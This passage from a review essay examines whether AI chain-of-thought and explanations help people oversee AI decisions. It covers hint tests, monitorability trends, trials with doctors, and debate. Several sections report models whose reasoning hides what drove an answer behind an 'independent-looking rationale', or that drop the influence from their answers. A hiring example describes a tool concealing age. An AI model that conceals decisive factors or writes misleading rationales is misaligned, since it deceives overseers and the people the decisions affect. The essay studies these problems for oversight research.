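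The most detailed evidence on a recent model, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is less encouraging. It covers an earlier version of the current GPT-6.2 Astra. In some of its tests, OpenAI added a hint or a similar change to the task, and a second model read Astra's chain to work out whether the change had influenced the answer. Across the whole set of tests, Astra's chains gave the second model less useful information than those of the previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol, for most chain lengths.

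OpenAI attributes most of the decline to shorter chains, some nearly or completely empty, that leave out the evidence a reader would need. Longer chains mostly closed the gap, but not on a set of health questions called "Patient Opinion", where the added material shifted Astra's answers but the chain contained "an independent-looking rationale". The recruiter with the "strong candidate" note would face the same risk. But on these health questions, Astra's final answers cited the added material more often than its predecessor's did, so a user who read only the answer would have learned more than before.

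The UK's AI Security Institute sees a similar trend across developers. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) report that many of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, some faster than they had expected. They focus mainly on catching AI agents that misbehave, but a loan officer or recruiter who wants to know what drove a recommendation depends on some of the same properties.

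### Asking people which sentence mattered

Hint tests examine the chain itself, while *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) examines whether people can tell which parts of a raw trace influenced what the model wrote next.

Two models, DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen3-32B, each solved 15 grade-school word problems. The researchers split the reasoning traces into sentences and picked a target sentence. They deleted one earlier sentence at a time, keeping the rest, and had the model write the target sentence again. They did this for every earlier sentence except the one just before the target. The models always chose the most likely next word, so random variation could not produce a different sentence. If the new sentence differed clearly in meaning from the original, the deleted sentence had influenced the target.

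Levy and colleagues turned the results into 50 multiple-choice questions. Each question showed a trace up to the target sentence, with four of the earlier sentences marked. Participants had to pick the only one of the four whose deletion had changed the target. As a clue, they saw how the model's replacement sentence began. Eighty people with at least a bachelor's degree answered all 50 questions, and the better scorers earned a bonus.

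Participants chose the right sentence 29.0% of the time, when guessing would have given 25%. The best participant scored 48%. People who had a scientific background or used AI more often did no better than others, and spending longer on a question didn't help. On half of the questions, at least 50% of participants chose the same sentence, but that choice was right on only 40% of those questions. Participants were right 37.8% of the time on DeepSeek-R1's traces and 20.9% on Qwen3's, which is worse than guessing.

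Levy and colleagues conclude that the process people infer from a trace differs fundamentally from the process that produced it. Their examples suggest a narrower conclusion. In one, the model works out how far James runs in a week if he does three 60-metre sprints three times a week. Readers have to choose which earlier sentence led the model to write "Each sprint is 60 meters." Most would probably choose the one that gives the length of a sprint. The correct choice is "Hmm, let me break this down step by step," because without that sentence the model started by planning what to work out first.

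In another question, the target is "Wait, is that right?" and the sentence that influenced it is "Okay, let's see." Both sentences affect the pace of the model's writing, such as whether it pauses to check or moves on to the total, but neither is part of the argument. A person looking for the sentence that supports the target would repeatedly get such questions wrong, which may be why people scored below chance on Qwen3's traces.

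The deletion method also understates the importance of facts that appear more than once. One sentence in the reasoning chain repeated the length of James's sprints, which the problem had already given. When the researchers deleted that sentence, the model could still read the length in the problem, so the deletion changed nothing. The test therefore classed the sentence as unimportant, although nobody could solve the problem without that fact.

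Some questions did follow the argument. In a problem about a dance class, the target sentence divided 16 by 4, and the sentence that mattered to it was "Let me calculate 25% of 16", which was also the most common choice. But Levy and colleagues don't report accuracy separately for questions like this and questions about filler, so we can't tell how much the 29% reflects people misunderstanding the argument and how much it reflects the oddity of the questions.

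The problems were also very easy for the models, which solved all of them. A model that barely needs to write out its working can produce a trace in which few sentences contribute to the solution. The researchers checked only whether a deletion changed the next sentence, not whether it changed the final answer. A deletion might have altered the wording for a line or two without changing the total.

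The experiment therefore gives good evidence that people can't reconstruct, sentence by sentence, how a trace unfolded. A sentence may look important even if the model didn't rely on it. The experiment didn't test whether people would misjudge which facts in a loan file drove a recommendation, or whether they can tell a right answer from a wrong one. Raw traces may have helped people tell right answers from wrong ones in Palod and colleagues' experiment on science problems.

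### Readable text and what summaries leave out

Raw traces are also unpleasant to read. In *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?*, Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati (2025) asked 100 people to rate, from 1 to 5, the reasoning beside five answers to questions about which events overlapped in time. Each person saw one of four forms: DeepSeek-R1's raw trace, a summary of it in under 100 words, a post-hoc explanation, or a short, correct-by-construction chain that a simple program had built from the relevant facts.

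| | Raw trace | Summary | Post-hoc explanation | Program-built chain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "I could follow each step" | 3.46 | 4.54 | 4.28 | 4.84 |
| "No major gaps or missing steps" | 3.33 | 4.54 | 4.26 | 4.72 |
| Mental demand | 4.65 | 2.87 | 2.92 | 2.31 |
| Frustration | 4.58 | 2.04 | 2.42 | 2.42 |

Bhambri and colleagues also trained smaller models on the four kinds of text. Three of the four models learned most from the raw traces, which people found hardest to follow, so text that helps a model reach right answers is not necessarily useful to people.

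These ratings don't measure whether people understood the reasoning or judged the answers correctly. Bhambri and colleagues' "faithfulness" rating measures whether the chain has gaps and fits the facts in the passage, not whether it matches what the model did. They report significance tests only for the difference between raw traces and program-built chains. With 25 people in each group, the gap between summaries and post-hoc explanations could easily be due to chance, although the gap between raw traces and everything else is large.

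The second row of the table shows that people who read a summary of under 100 words noticed fewer gaps than people who read the whole trace, even though a summary that short has to leave out most of a long trace. Summarising removes the repetition and changes of direction that signal something might be missing.

The trace may not reflect what determined the answer, and a summary may not reflect the trace, so the real reason can be lost at either step. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) gives some idea of how much the second step could lose. It compares the trace with the final answer text in 10,506 cases where a hint had influenced a model.

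| Where the hint appeared | Share of cases |
|---|---|
| Trace and answer | 32.4% |
| Trace only | 55.4% |
| Answer only | 0.5% |
| Neither | 11.8% |

The trace mentioned the hint in almost nine out of ten cases, but when it did, the answer left the hint out 63% of the time. A model instructed to summarize the trace might keep more of what matters. If it kept no more than these answers did, someone who saw only the summary would learn about the hint in about a third of cases. These figures are based on keyword counts, so some traces may have mentioned the hint without indicating that it had any influence.

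People who use the main American models can't check for such losses, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google withhold the raw trace. Davies and Bearman recommend that developers give the trace to governments, accredited researchers and other qualified outsiders, partly because outsiders can't confirm a developer's own faithfulness scores without it. According to OpenAI, up to 80% of the reasoning summaries were missing as well when the AI Security Institute tested GPT-6 Astra on long simulated cyberattacks.

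### Is a chain of thought an explanation?

Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* that a chain can be fluent and plausible without matching the process that led to the answer, so people shouldn't treat it as an account of that process. The hint tests support this view, as does Levy and colleagues' finding, to the extent that it shows readers filling in connections that weren't there.

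Emmons and colleagues (2025) offer the main reply in *When Chain of Thought is Necessary, Language Models Struggle to Evade Monitors*. Their argument depends on how hard the task is. If a model can't do a task without writing out intermediate steps, those steps have to be in the text, where a reader can find them. Similarly, someone who multiplies two six-digit numbers on paper may leave out a lot, but will write down the partial products because they are needed to get the result.

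Both positions can be right, because they are about different tasks. A model can often answer a multiple-choice question without a reasoning chain, and it can follow a hint without mentioning it. Hint tests therefore mostly examine cases in which the model doesn't need to write out its real reason. This fits OpenAI's tests, in which longer chains generally revealed more about what the model had done.

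The necessity argument is strongest for long calculations and weakest for quick overall judgements. It is therefore less reassuring about systems that the AI Act classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring and lending, where many decisions are quick overall judgements. A model can score a CV or a loan application in one step, without writing out any reasoning first, so an applicant's postcode can affect the score even if the model never mentions it.

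The range of tasks that require a chain is also shrinking. The AI Security Institute measured how difficult a mathematics problem a model can solve half the time without a chain, with difficulty defined as the time people need to solve it. OpenAI reports a result of 30.9 minutes for GPT-6 Astra, compared with 3.6 minutes for GPT-5.6 Sol. The institute warns that Astra's figure may be inflated if its training data included some of the problems. Even so, a sizeable increase would mean that models no longer need a chain for some problems that recently required one.

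Mayne and colleagues defend explanations in a different way. They accept that unfaithful explanations are common, but argue that a faithful explanation should help an observer predict what the model will do in similar cases, and that researchers can measure this. Their method has four steps:

1. A model answers a question about a case, such as whether a patient has heart disease, and explains its answer.
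2. The researchers pick a similar case from the same dataset that differs in one or two features, such as the patient's age.
3. A second model predicts the first model's answer to the new case, once without seeing the explanation and once with it.
4. The first model answers the new case, which shows whether each prediction was right.

The score is the share of the possible improvement that the explanation delivers:

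score = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without).

If predictions are right 70% of the time without the explanation and 79% with it, accuracy rises by 9 of a possible 30 points, so the explanation scores 30%. Mayne and colleagues found scores from 11.0% to 36.5% across 18 models and 7,000 pairs of cases. They reached the same conclusion using reasoning traces instead of explanations written for users.

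This is evidence that explanations contain information about how a model decides. But in all five model families, roughly nine tenths of the benefit didn't depend on the model explaining itself. When the researchers substituted an explanation from a different model that had given the same answer, the score fell only slightly, for example from 35.9% to 31.7% for the GPT-5 models and from 30.2% to 28.0% for the Claude 4.5 models. The remaining benefit was statistically reliable in every family, which suggests that models have some access to their own decision-making.

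The scores are also averages, and between 5% and 15% of explanations were "highly misleading", meaning that all five predicting models got the new case wrong after reading them. Since the predictors were models, the results don't show that people would use the explanations equally well.

The disagreement is partly about what an explanation is for. Barez and colleagues want a description of the process, and a text that is sometimes badly wrong about the process fails that standard. Researchers who want better predictions, or a better chance of catching misbehaviour, can use an imperfect text if it helps on average. But an overseer usually has one applicant and one chain, and can't tell whether that chain is among the misleading minority. Palod and colleagues cite an experiment by Sharma and colleagues in which people who saw a single explanation trusted the answer just as much when the explanation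 was unfaithful.

### When a hidden factor matters

Suppose a screening tool recommends rejecting a 56-year-old applicant for a job as payroll manager. It gives three reasons:

1. The applicant has used the company's payroll software for three years, and the advertisement asks for five "ideally".
2. The applicant has never managed more than four people.
3. The CV lists no recent training.

The recruiter checks each statement against the CV and finds that all of them are true. But the tool lowered the score because of the year the applicant left university, which shows roughly how old the applicant is. If the recruiter changed only that year, the score would rise from 48 to 71, and the tool would recommend an interview.

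The chain omits the role of age, though it contains no false statement or contradiction. Readers in Park and colleagues' study caught omissions least often of all the kinds of error. The recruiter approves a rejection based on age and may tell the applicant, in good faith, that the problem was experience. A recruiter who believes the chain will also be wrong about other cases, such as expecting the tool to reject a 30-year-old with the same record when it wouldn't.

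Suppose another job requires a valid forklift licence, and the tool recommends rejecting an applicant because the licence expired in March. The recruiter checks the licence and confirms that it did. Even if something else produced the model's score, the unfaithful chain does no harm to this decision, because the stated reason is enough to reject the applicant and the recruiter can check it.

The payroll reasons are as easy to check as the licence, but they don't determine the decision. They are weaknesses to weigh against strengths, and the company has probably hired people with all three, so another factor could have decided the outcome. An overseer can tell the two cases apart by asking whether the stated reasons, if true, would lead to the same decision for every applicant. If they would, the recruiter can rely on the check. If not, every line of the chain can be accurate even though the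 deciding factor is missing.

Even the licence check protects only the individual decision. The tool might flag expired licences for older applicants but ignore them for younger ones. Every rejection would be correct, but the pattern would still be unfair to older people. No recruiter could discover this by reading the chains one at a time.

How often models conceal factors like age is uncertain, but Mayne and colleagues describe a clear example involving gender. They gave GPT-5.2 a dilemma in which a car would kill four men if it went straight on and four women if it swerved. The model chose to go straight on, citing a principle of not taking active measures. When they swapped the men and the women, the model chose to swerve, again sparing the women.

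Their broader results are more reassuring. When models predicted people's incomes, changing a person's sex, race or age did not make highly misleading explanations more likely, but changing their education or occupation, which are obviously relevant to income, did. However, predicting income from census data differs from choosing whom to interview, so a company can't assume that its own tool behaves the same way.

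A company can test this directly by running the same CVs through the tool with different graduation years and comparing the scores. This applies the logic of the hint test to a factor that matters in practice, and it works whether or not the tool displays any reasoning.

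## Do professionals judge better when the AI gives its reasons?

Under the AI Act, the people who oversee high-risk systems will mostly be trained staff doing their ordinary jobs, but most experiments have tested volunteers on unfamiliar tasks. Researchers have also run trials with professionals, mainly doctors, but many of these compare people who have an AI with people who don't, so they can't show what the reasons add to the recommendation.

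### What a recommendation does on its own

*Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a typical trial from 2024, in which 50 physicians had an hour to work through up to six written cases. The median score for diagnostic reasoning was 76% among those with access to a language model and 74% among those with only conventional resources, a difference that could be due to chance. The model working alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the physicians without access to it. Doctors evidently left much of the model's ability unused, but the trial varied only their access to the model, not whether it gave reasons.

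A wrong recommendation can make professionals much less accurate even when the AI gives no reasons for it. *Augmentation or erosion* reports an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues, who asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms on the standard scale of suspicion. Each image came with a rating supposedly from a new AI product. The first ten ratings were all correct, to make the system credible, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the rating was wrong, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. *An Exploratory Study* describes a trial by Jabbour and colleagues (2023) in which clinicians also became significantly less accurate when they used an AI deliberately biased against groups such as elderly or obese patients. Some clinicians saw only the AI's predictions, while others also saw image explanations.

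*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on a machine's output automatically or too much. A recommendation without reasons can cause it, so a trial that adds reasons has to measure whether they weaken or strengthen the bias.

### Trials that isolate the reasons

Like Jabbour and colleagues' trial, four more recent trials compare professionals who saw a recommendation with reasons to those who saw only the recommendation.

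Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, asked 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 patients from a short description and a scan. One group worked without AI. The others saw GPT-4's diagnosis with little or no explanation, its diagnosis with step-by-step reasons, or a ranked list of five possible diagnoses with a brief justification for each.

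In *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues (2025) had 153 primary care physicians diagnose skin diseases from photographs. An image classifier suggested a diagnosis with a confidence level. Some physicians saw only this, while others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation that GPT-4V wrote afterwards.

*Dermatologist-like explainable AI enhances melanoma diagnosis* compares dermatologists' accuracy with a standard AI and with one that explains itself.

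In a study outside medicine, *Narrative AI and the Human-AI Oversight Paradox in Evaluating Early-Stage Innovations* (Lane, Boussioux and colleagues, 2025), 228 people screened 48 entries to a real innovation competition. They worked alone, with GPT-4's recommendation to pass or fail each entry, or with the recommendation and a written rationale.

The table gives the effects on accuracy in percentage points, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets where available.

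| Trial | Recommendation alone, compared with no AI | Recommendation with reasons, compared with recommendation alone |
|---|---|---|
| Spitzer and colleagues | +5.0 (−1.8 to 11.8) | +7.2 (0.3 to 14.2) |
| Xu and colleagues | +25.8 (16.8 to 34.9) | −8.1 (−20.7 to 4.4) |
| *Dermatologist-like explainable AI* | – | +2.8 |
| Lane and colleagues | Better decisions | More agreement with the AI, but no better decisions |

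The trials are few and their results conflict, so they provide only weak evidence. The review *Artificial Intelligence in Gastroenterology* still recommends that future studies compare predictions with and without explanations.

### Why the radiologists did better

The radiology trial is the strongest evidence that step-by-step reasons help professionals. Spitzer and colleagues conclude that the reasons helped radiologists recognise and correct the AI's errors. However, the radiologists who saw reasons also received 16 correct diagnoses, while the other group received 15, because asking GPT-4 to reason step by step raised its accuracy from 75% to 80%.

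Spitzer and colleagues report how often radiologists gave the same diagnosis as the AI, separately for sound and faulty explanations. Pooling these rates, with case counts inferred from the percentages, shows where the gain came from.

| | Diagnosis alone | Step-by-step reasons |
|---|---|---|
| AI diagnoses that were right | 75% | 80% |
| Right diagnoses adopted | 88.9% | 92.4% |
| Wrong diagnoses adopted | 28.3% | 30.4% |
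| Discrimination (d′) | 1.8 | 1.9 |

Radiologists adopted a correct AI diagnosis in 66.7% of all judgements in the first group (88.9% of 75%) and 73.9% in the second (92.4% of 80%). That difference accounts for the entire 7.2-point gain. If the AI had been equally accurate in both groups, the higher adoption rate would have added less than 3 points. Radiologists who saw reasons adopted wrong diagnoses about as often as those who didn't, so there is no sign that the reasons helped them catch errors.

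They also seem to have paid little attention to whether the reasons were sound. They adopted 94.0% of the AI's correct diagnoses when the explanation was faulty and 90.8% when it was sound. Perhaps they could see the disease on the scan and didn't need the explanation. That would be a good use of expertise, but it would mean the reasons made little difference.

Spitzer and colleagues tried to remove the effect of the better AI in two ways. In a regression that adjusted for whether the diagnosis and explanation were correct, radiologists still did better with step-by-step reasons (*P* = 0.016). The researchers also looked only at cases where the AI's diagnosis and explanation were equally right or equally wrong in every group. In those cases, radiologists were right 94.0% of the time with step-by-step reasons and 89.6% with the diagnosis alone, but the difference was not significant. The percentages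 imply that only eight cases qualified, so the trial can't rule out a modest benefit.

Radiologists did not perform significantly better with the ranked list of five diagnoses than without AI. When the first diagnosis on the list was wrong, they adopted it at least 63% of the time. Spitzer and colleagues suggest that a list of five makes doctors less likely to consider diagnoses that aren't on it.

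### Why the other trials found no gain

In Xu and colleagues' trial, doctors' accuracy improved less with written explanations than with any other format. But only about 38 doctors saw each format, and the difference between written explanations and the bare prediction could easily be due to chance. The trial therefore doesn't support the claim that reasons improve accuracy, but it doesn't show that they reduce it.

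The written explanations may have helped doctors know when to doubt themselves. The correlation between a doctor's confidence and accuracy was 0.49 with written explanations and 0.08 without AI. When the AI was wrong, every format except the written explanations weakened this correlation. A closer match between confidence and accuracy could be valuable in practice, because a doctor who is unsure can order a test or ask a colleague. In Fernandes and colleagues' experiment, by contrast, volunteers' confidence did not separate right answers from wrong ones any better when they saw the AI's reasoning.

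Lane and colleagues' results look more like persuasion. Across 3,002 decisions, screeners with AI were 19% more likely to agree with its recommendations, especially its recommendations to reject. Adding rationales to the recommendations increased agreement further but did not improve decisions. Screeners agreed more when the rationale was persuasive and its judgements on different criteria were consistent, which suggests that they treated coherence as a sign of a good recommendation.

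Wright (2026), in *AI explanations may do more harm than good*, reports that a newer version of the paper has a more negative result. In the 2025 version, people made better decisions with either kind of AI support than alone, but in the newer version only the bare recommendations helped. Rationales led screeners to reject more entries that an independent expert panel thought should have advanced, and made them less likely to overrule the AI when it was wrong.

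Wright describes all 228 screeners as experienced, but *The Future of Decision-Making*, from the Harvard Business School AI Institute, counts 72 experts and 156 non-expert community screeners. The panel's opinion is also an imperfect standard, because nobody yet knew which ideas would succeed.

None of these four trials involved recruiters or loan officers. Screening innovations is probably closest to their work, since it also means judging many applications against partly subjective criteria. Wrong rejections are hard to notice in all three jobs.

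### Does expertise protect people?

Professionals can check an explanation against what they know. If an AI's explanation cites spiky edges on a lung nodule, a radiologist can look for them on the scan, but a patient has to trust the AI. In Zewe, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, Xu suggests that clinicians already have a diagnosis in mind when they read an explanation, whereas non-experts may use it to form their opinion.

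Xu and colleagues also tested 623 members of the public, who decided whether photographs showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Explanations made them follow the AI more, whether or not it was right:

| Change in the public's accuracy | Prediction alone | With written explanation |
|---|---|---|
| When the AI was right | +8.6 points | +13.4 points |
| When the AI was wrong | −14.6 points | −21.1 points |

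Wrong predictions barely changed the doctors' accuracy, with or without explanations. Xu and colleagues conclude that doctors resist bad advice, but the doctors' accuracy also had little room to fall. They had to name the disease themselves, a much harder task than the public's, and without AI their first diagnosis was right only 11.5% of the time. If the photographs with wrong predictions were about as hard as the rest, doctors who accepted every wrong prediction would have lost at most about 11 or 12 percentage points. The public's accuracy started at 69.7%, so it could fall much further. A doctor who replaced one wrong diagnosis with the AI's different wrong diagnosis would also show no change in accuracy.

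The researchers also gave the same task to 320 medical students, who were more often "deferential" than the doctors, meaning that they got answers right only when the AI was right. But each person saw only two or three wrong AI predictions. With an 11.5% chance of getting each of those cases right, about three quarters of doctors would get none right even if they ignored the AI. The students may therefore have seemed more deferential partly because they knew less dermatology.

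Dratsch and colleagues' mammogram experiment is better evidence that experience helps, because radiologists at every level started at about 80% accuracy. When the AI's rating was wrong, very experienced radiologists lost 37 points and inexperienced ones lost 60, so experience reduced the harm by less than half. But the AI gave them no reasons, so the experiment doesn't show whether experts are also better at resisting a bad argument.

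Expertise could also make people more easily misled by an AI's reasons. A model can write in the terms doctors use with one another, so a doctor may treat its explanation like a colleague's opinion. Naming a feature may also change what someone sees. Xu and colleagues suggest that a phrase such as "irregular border" leads lay people to reinterpret an ambiguous mole to fit the diagnosis. A specialist might do the same with an unclear scan.

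In an early test, Umerenkov, Zubkova and Nesterov (*Deciphering Diagnoses*, 2023) found that explanations from a language model made three experienced doctors significantly more likely to agree with the diagnoses they were given. *The Narrative AI Advantage*, an earlier paper by Ayoubi, Boussioux and colleagues from the innovation-screening project, reports that rationales influenced subjective assessments at all levels of expertise. Both results suggest that explanations can sway experts, though neither shows that experts are easier to persuade than other people.

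### Professional sources behind a wrong answer

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) looked more closely at when doctors change their minds. They asked 46 dermatology physicians from 21 countries to answer 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI's answer with passages from guidelines, textbooks and case reports. They said whether each passage supported the AI's answer, and could revise their own answer.

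Doctors' accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6% after they saw the AI's answers and sources. They corrected 110 wrong answers and changed 23 right answers to wrong ones. But every doctor saw both, so the gain can't be credited to the sources. The published figures also imply that the AI was right on 87.5% of the 192 questions that three doctors rated, so doctors might have gained even more by accepting all its answers.

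The next table covers only cases where the doctor and the AI initially disagreed and one of them was right.

| | Doctor saw a supporting source | Doctor saw no supporting source |
|---|---|---|
| AI right, doctor changed to its answer | 76.9% (93 of 121) | 34.0% (17 of 50) |
| AI wrong, doctor kept the right answer | 34.8% (8 of 23) | 92.0% (23 of 25) |

Doctors who had just answered a question correctly gave up their answer in 15 of 23 cases when a source seemed to support a wrong one.

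The doctors themselves judged whether a source was supportive, so the table doesn't prove that sources changed their minds. A doctor who found the AI's answer convincing for another reason may have read the source more generously. Chanda and colleagues reminded participants to rate support separately from correctness, which reduces this problem but can't remove it.

Doctors also had good reason to give weight to sources. When most of the doctors who rated the sources found at least one supportive, the AI was right on 92.9% of questions, compared with 65.8% of the others. A doctor who follows well-supported answers will usually be right, but will occasionally accept a wrong answer that looks just as well supported. Sources did make Kim and colleagues' volunteers accept fewer wrong answers, presumably because many of those answers conflicted with the sources.

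### Rare errors and full caseloads

The AI was wrong about 20% to 25% of the time in the radiology trial, about 21% in the primary care trial and on 30% of the later mammograms. Experimenters need frequent errors because if an AI is wrong 2% of the time and each participant sees 20 cases, two thirds of participants will never see an error.

An overseer of a good system works under very different conditions. Suppose overseers, like the radiologists who saw step-by-step reasons, reject about 70% of wrong recommendations and 8% of right ones. The table shows what would happen over 1,000 recommendations.

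| | AI right 80% of the time | AI right 98% of the time |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong recommendations | 200 | 20 |
| Wrong recommendations rejected | 140 | 14 |
| Right recommendations rejected | 64 | 78 |
| Share of rejections that are justified | 69% | 15% |

The overseers are equally good at spotting errors in both columns, but with the better system, 85% of their rejections are mistakes. Overseers who get feedback will learn that their doubts are usually unfounded and may stop acting on them, and they would then miss more of the 20 errors. Displaying reasons would help only if it considerably improved discrimination (d′), which hardly changed in the radiology trial.

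Checking is also less worthwhile when errors are rare. The step-by-step explanations in the radiology trial averaged 189 words, compared with 63 for the plain outputs. At 240 words a minute, reading the longer version takes about half a minute more per case, or half an hour a day for someone with 60 cases. Those 60 cases would include 12 errors at a 20% error rate, but only about one at 2%. If Vasconcelos and colleagues are right that people check when the benefit seems worth the effort, many overseers would stop reading the reasons when errors are that rare.

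In research described in Wharton's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*, Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon similarly conclude that as an AI becomes more reliable, motivating people to oversee it properly becomes harder and more expensive for an organisation.

The experiments also gave people more time than many jobs allow. Spitzer and colleagues set no upper time limit, and physicians with a language model in the 2024 trial spent an average of almost nine minutes on each case. People under time pressure might skip the reasons, so displaying them would neither help nor mislead. Worse, they might read just enough to feel reassured. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, reports that people defer to an AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations do not consistently reduce automation bias. Having less time would presumably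 make verification harder.

*Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* points out that most randomised trials of language models in diagnosis have used fixed written cases or structured tasks. In a real consultation, doctors can test an AI's reasons by asking another question or examining the patient, which they can't do with a photograph.

*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a trial in working clinics that is more reassuring about automation bias. The trial compared notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help with notes by doctors who didn't. A statistical classifier could barely distinguish the two sets, which the researchers take as strong evidence that doctors did not simply copy the chatbot's assessments. But the notes would look the same whether doctors had weighed those assessments carefully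 or hardly read them.

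## Which ways of presenting reasons improve judgement?

In the trials with professionals, reasons in favour of a recommendation did little to help people catch wrong recommendations. Designers have also tried arguing both sides, dividing the argument into steps that people can check one at a time, marking the parts most likely to be wrong, and having people decide before they see the AI's answer. Any of these might reduce overreliance just by making people more cautious, so the test is whether people also get better at telling right recommendations from wrong ones.

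### Arguments for and against

In *Large Language Models Help Humans Verify Truthfulness*, Si, Goyal and colleagues (2023) asked 80 people to each judge whether 20 claims were true, such as "Only one spacecraft has visited Neptune and it has more than 13 moons." Other people had written the claims to be hard to judge, and half were true. ChatGPT read ten Wikipedia passages about each claim and gave a verdict, which was right 78% of the time.

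One group saw only the claims, and another saw ChatGPT's verdict with an explanation. A third saw two ChatGPT arguments side by side, one arguing that the claim was true and the other that it was false, with no overall verdict. A fourth saw the Wikipedia passages alone, and a fifth saw them with the verdict and explanation.

The table shows how often people reached the same verdict as ChatGPT, whether or not they had seen its verdict. The last three columns are calculated from those rates.

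| Shown with the claim | Agreed when ChatGPT was right | Agreed when ChatGPT was wrong | d′ | Accuracy, AI right 50% | Accuracy, AI right 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 51% | 0.25 | 55.0% | 59.8% |
| One-sided explanation | 87% | 65% | 0.74 | 61.0% | 81.8% |
| Two-sided explanation | 73% | 44% | 0.76 | 64.5% | 71.3% |
| Passages | 79% | 46% | 0.91 | 66.5% | 76.5% |
| Passages and one-sided explanation | 87% | 57% | 0.95 | 65.0% | 82.6% |

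Si and colleagues conclude that arguing both sides reduces overreliance. Compared with the one-sided explanation, it lowered agreement with wrong verdicts by 21 percentage points, but it also lowered agreement with right verdicts by 14 points. People became more sceptical overall, while their ability to tell right verdicts from wrong ones (d′) hardly changed. Palod and colleagues' two-sided explanations had a similar effect compared with one-sided ones.

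If both kinds of error are equally harmful, then at these rates the two-sided version is better only when the AI is right less than 60% of the time. For it to be better with an AI that is right 90% of the time, accepting a wrong verdict would have to be at least six times as harmful as rejecting a right one.

People's comments suggest that in about 42% of cases they chose the argument that seemed stronger. In another 27%, both arguments pointed to the same answer, because ChatGPT sometimes failed to defend the false side even when told to. A more capable model would probably defend either side convincingly, so readers would lose that clue. Even this early version sometimes did so by making things up. For example, when defending the false claim that the baseball manager Joe Torre ranked third in career wins, it asserted that he was third, although he ranked fifth.

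People did better on d′ with the passages than with the explanation, but they took about 2.5 minutes per claim instead of one. With 16 people in each group, the differences in d′ between the four kinds of help could easily be due to chance. No group saw ChatGPT's verdict without reasons, so the experiment can't show whether any way of giving reasons works better than the verdict alone.

### Debates between AI models

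Debate extends the two-sided idea by having two copies of a model defend opposite answers over several rounds, each replying to the other, before a person chooses between them. AI safety researchers proposed it in 2018 as a way for people to supervise systems that know more than they do. The researchers hope that defending a false claim against a capable opponent is harder than defending a true one.

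The usual comparison is with a single AI adviser that argues for one answer and is right half the time. Three experiments with human judges favour debate:

- Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, asked people about science-fiction stories that they had not read but the debaters had. Software marked which of the debaters' quotations really appeared in the story.
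- Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, asked 68 people about claims concerning COVID-19. Half of them held mainstream views on the subject and half were sceptics. The debaters cited reference sources.
- Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, used little-known scientific and technological developments, such as the history of supersonic passenger aircraft. The debaters had no privileged access to the right answers.

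| Subject of the debate | Accuracy without help | With a single adviser | With a debate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unread stories, with verified quotations | 60% | 78% | 88% |
| COVID-19 claims, with cited sources | 61.4% (adviser group), 63.2% (debate group) | 60.0% | 70.1% |
| Little-known technology | 51.3% (adviser group), 41.3% (debate group) | 48.8% | 57.6% |

The gains were largest where people could rely on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues limit their conclusion to such cases, because a debater who could invent quotations could make up a version of the story in which the wrong answer was right. The three experiments differ in too many other ways to prove that verification caused the larger gains, but Carro and colleagues' review of earlier work also suggests that it helped. In experiments where AI models acted as judges, debate did not consistently beat answering directly unless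 the debaters had information that the judge lacked.

The 16-point gain in the last row of the table is weaker evidence than it appears. The researchers deliberately included many people with false beliefs about the topic, so the debate group started below the 50% accuracy expected from guessing. Participants could have improved just by dropping those beliefs and guessing. The percentages imply that 92 people judged a debate, which puts the 95% confidence interval for their final accuracy at roughly 47% to 68%. Chance could also explain the 9-point gap between their final accuracy and that of people with a single adviser.

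Debates can also easily outperform an adviser that is wrong half the time. In Rahman and colleagues' experiment, people ended up agreeing with the adviser in 84% of the sessions in which it was right and 63% of those in which it was wrong. If those rates held, people would be as accurate with an adviser that was right 70% of the time as they were with the debates, and more accurate with a better adviser.

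In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) ran a more realistic test. They gave 192 people four hard questions each, on contract law, evidence law, medicine and the grammar of an invented language. Participants knew that the chatbot helping them was usually but not always right, and it was right on three of the four questions. Everyone could question the chatbot, but half first read its arguments for both possible answers.

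Those who read both arguments were right 73% of the time, compared with 69% for the others, but the difference was not significant. The chatbot alone was right 75% of the time. Reading both arguments made people more accurate when the chatbot was wrong. But they also moved about a third less towards its answer overall, and were not significantly more selective about when to follow it. As in Si and colleagues' experiment, people seem to have become more cautious about the chatbot's answers rather than better at judging them.

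Debate may still help people know when they are unsure. When Khan and colleagues counted only judgements made with at least 75% confidence, about two thirds of the questions remained, and accuracy on those was 94%. An organisation could send the other third to a second reviewer. Rahman and colleagues also found that confidence matched accuracy better after debates (Brier score 0.231, where lower is better) than after sessions with a single adviser (0.335). But in Recchia and colleagues' test, people who read both arguments had the worse Brier score (0.376 against 0.329), so the benefit isn't dependable.

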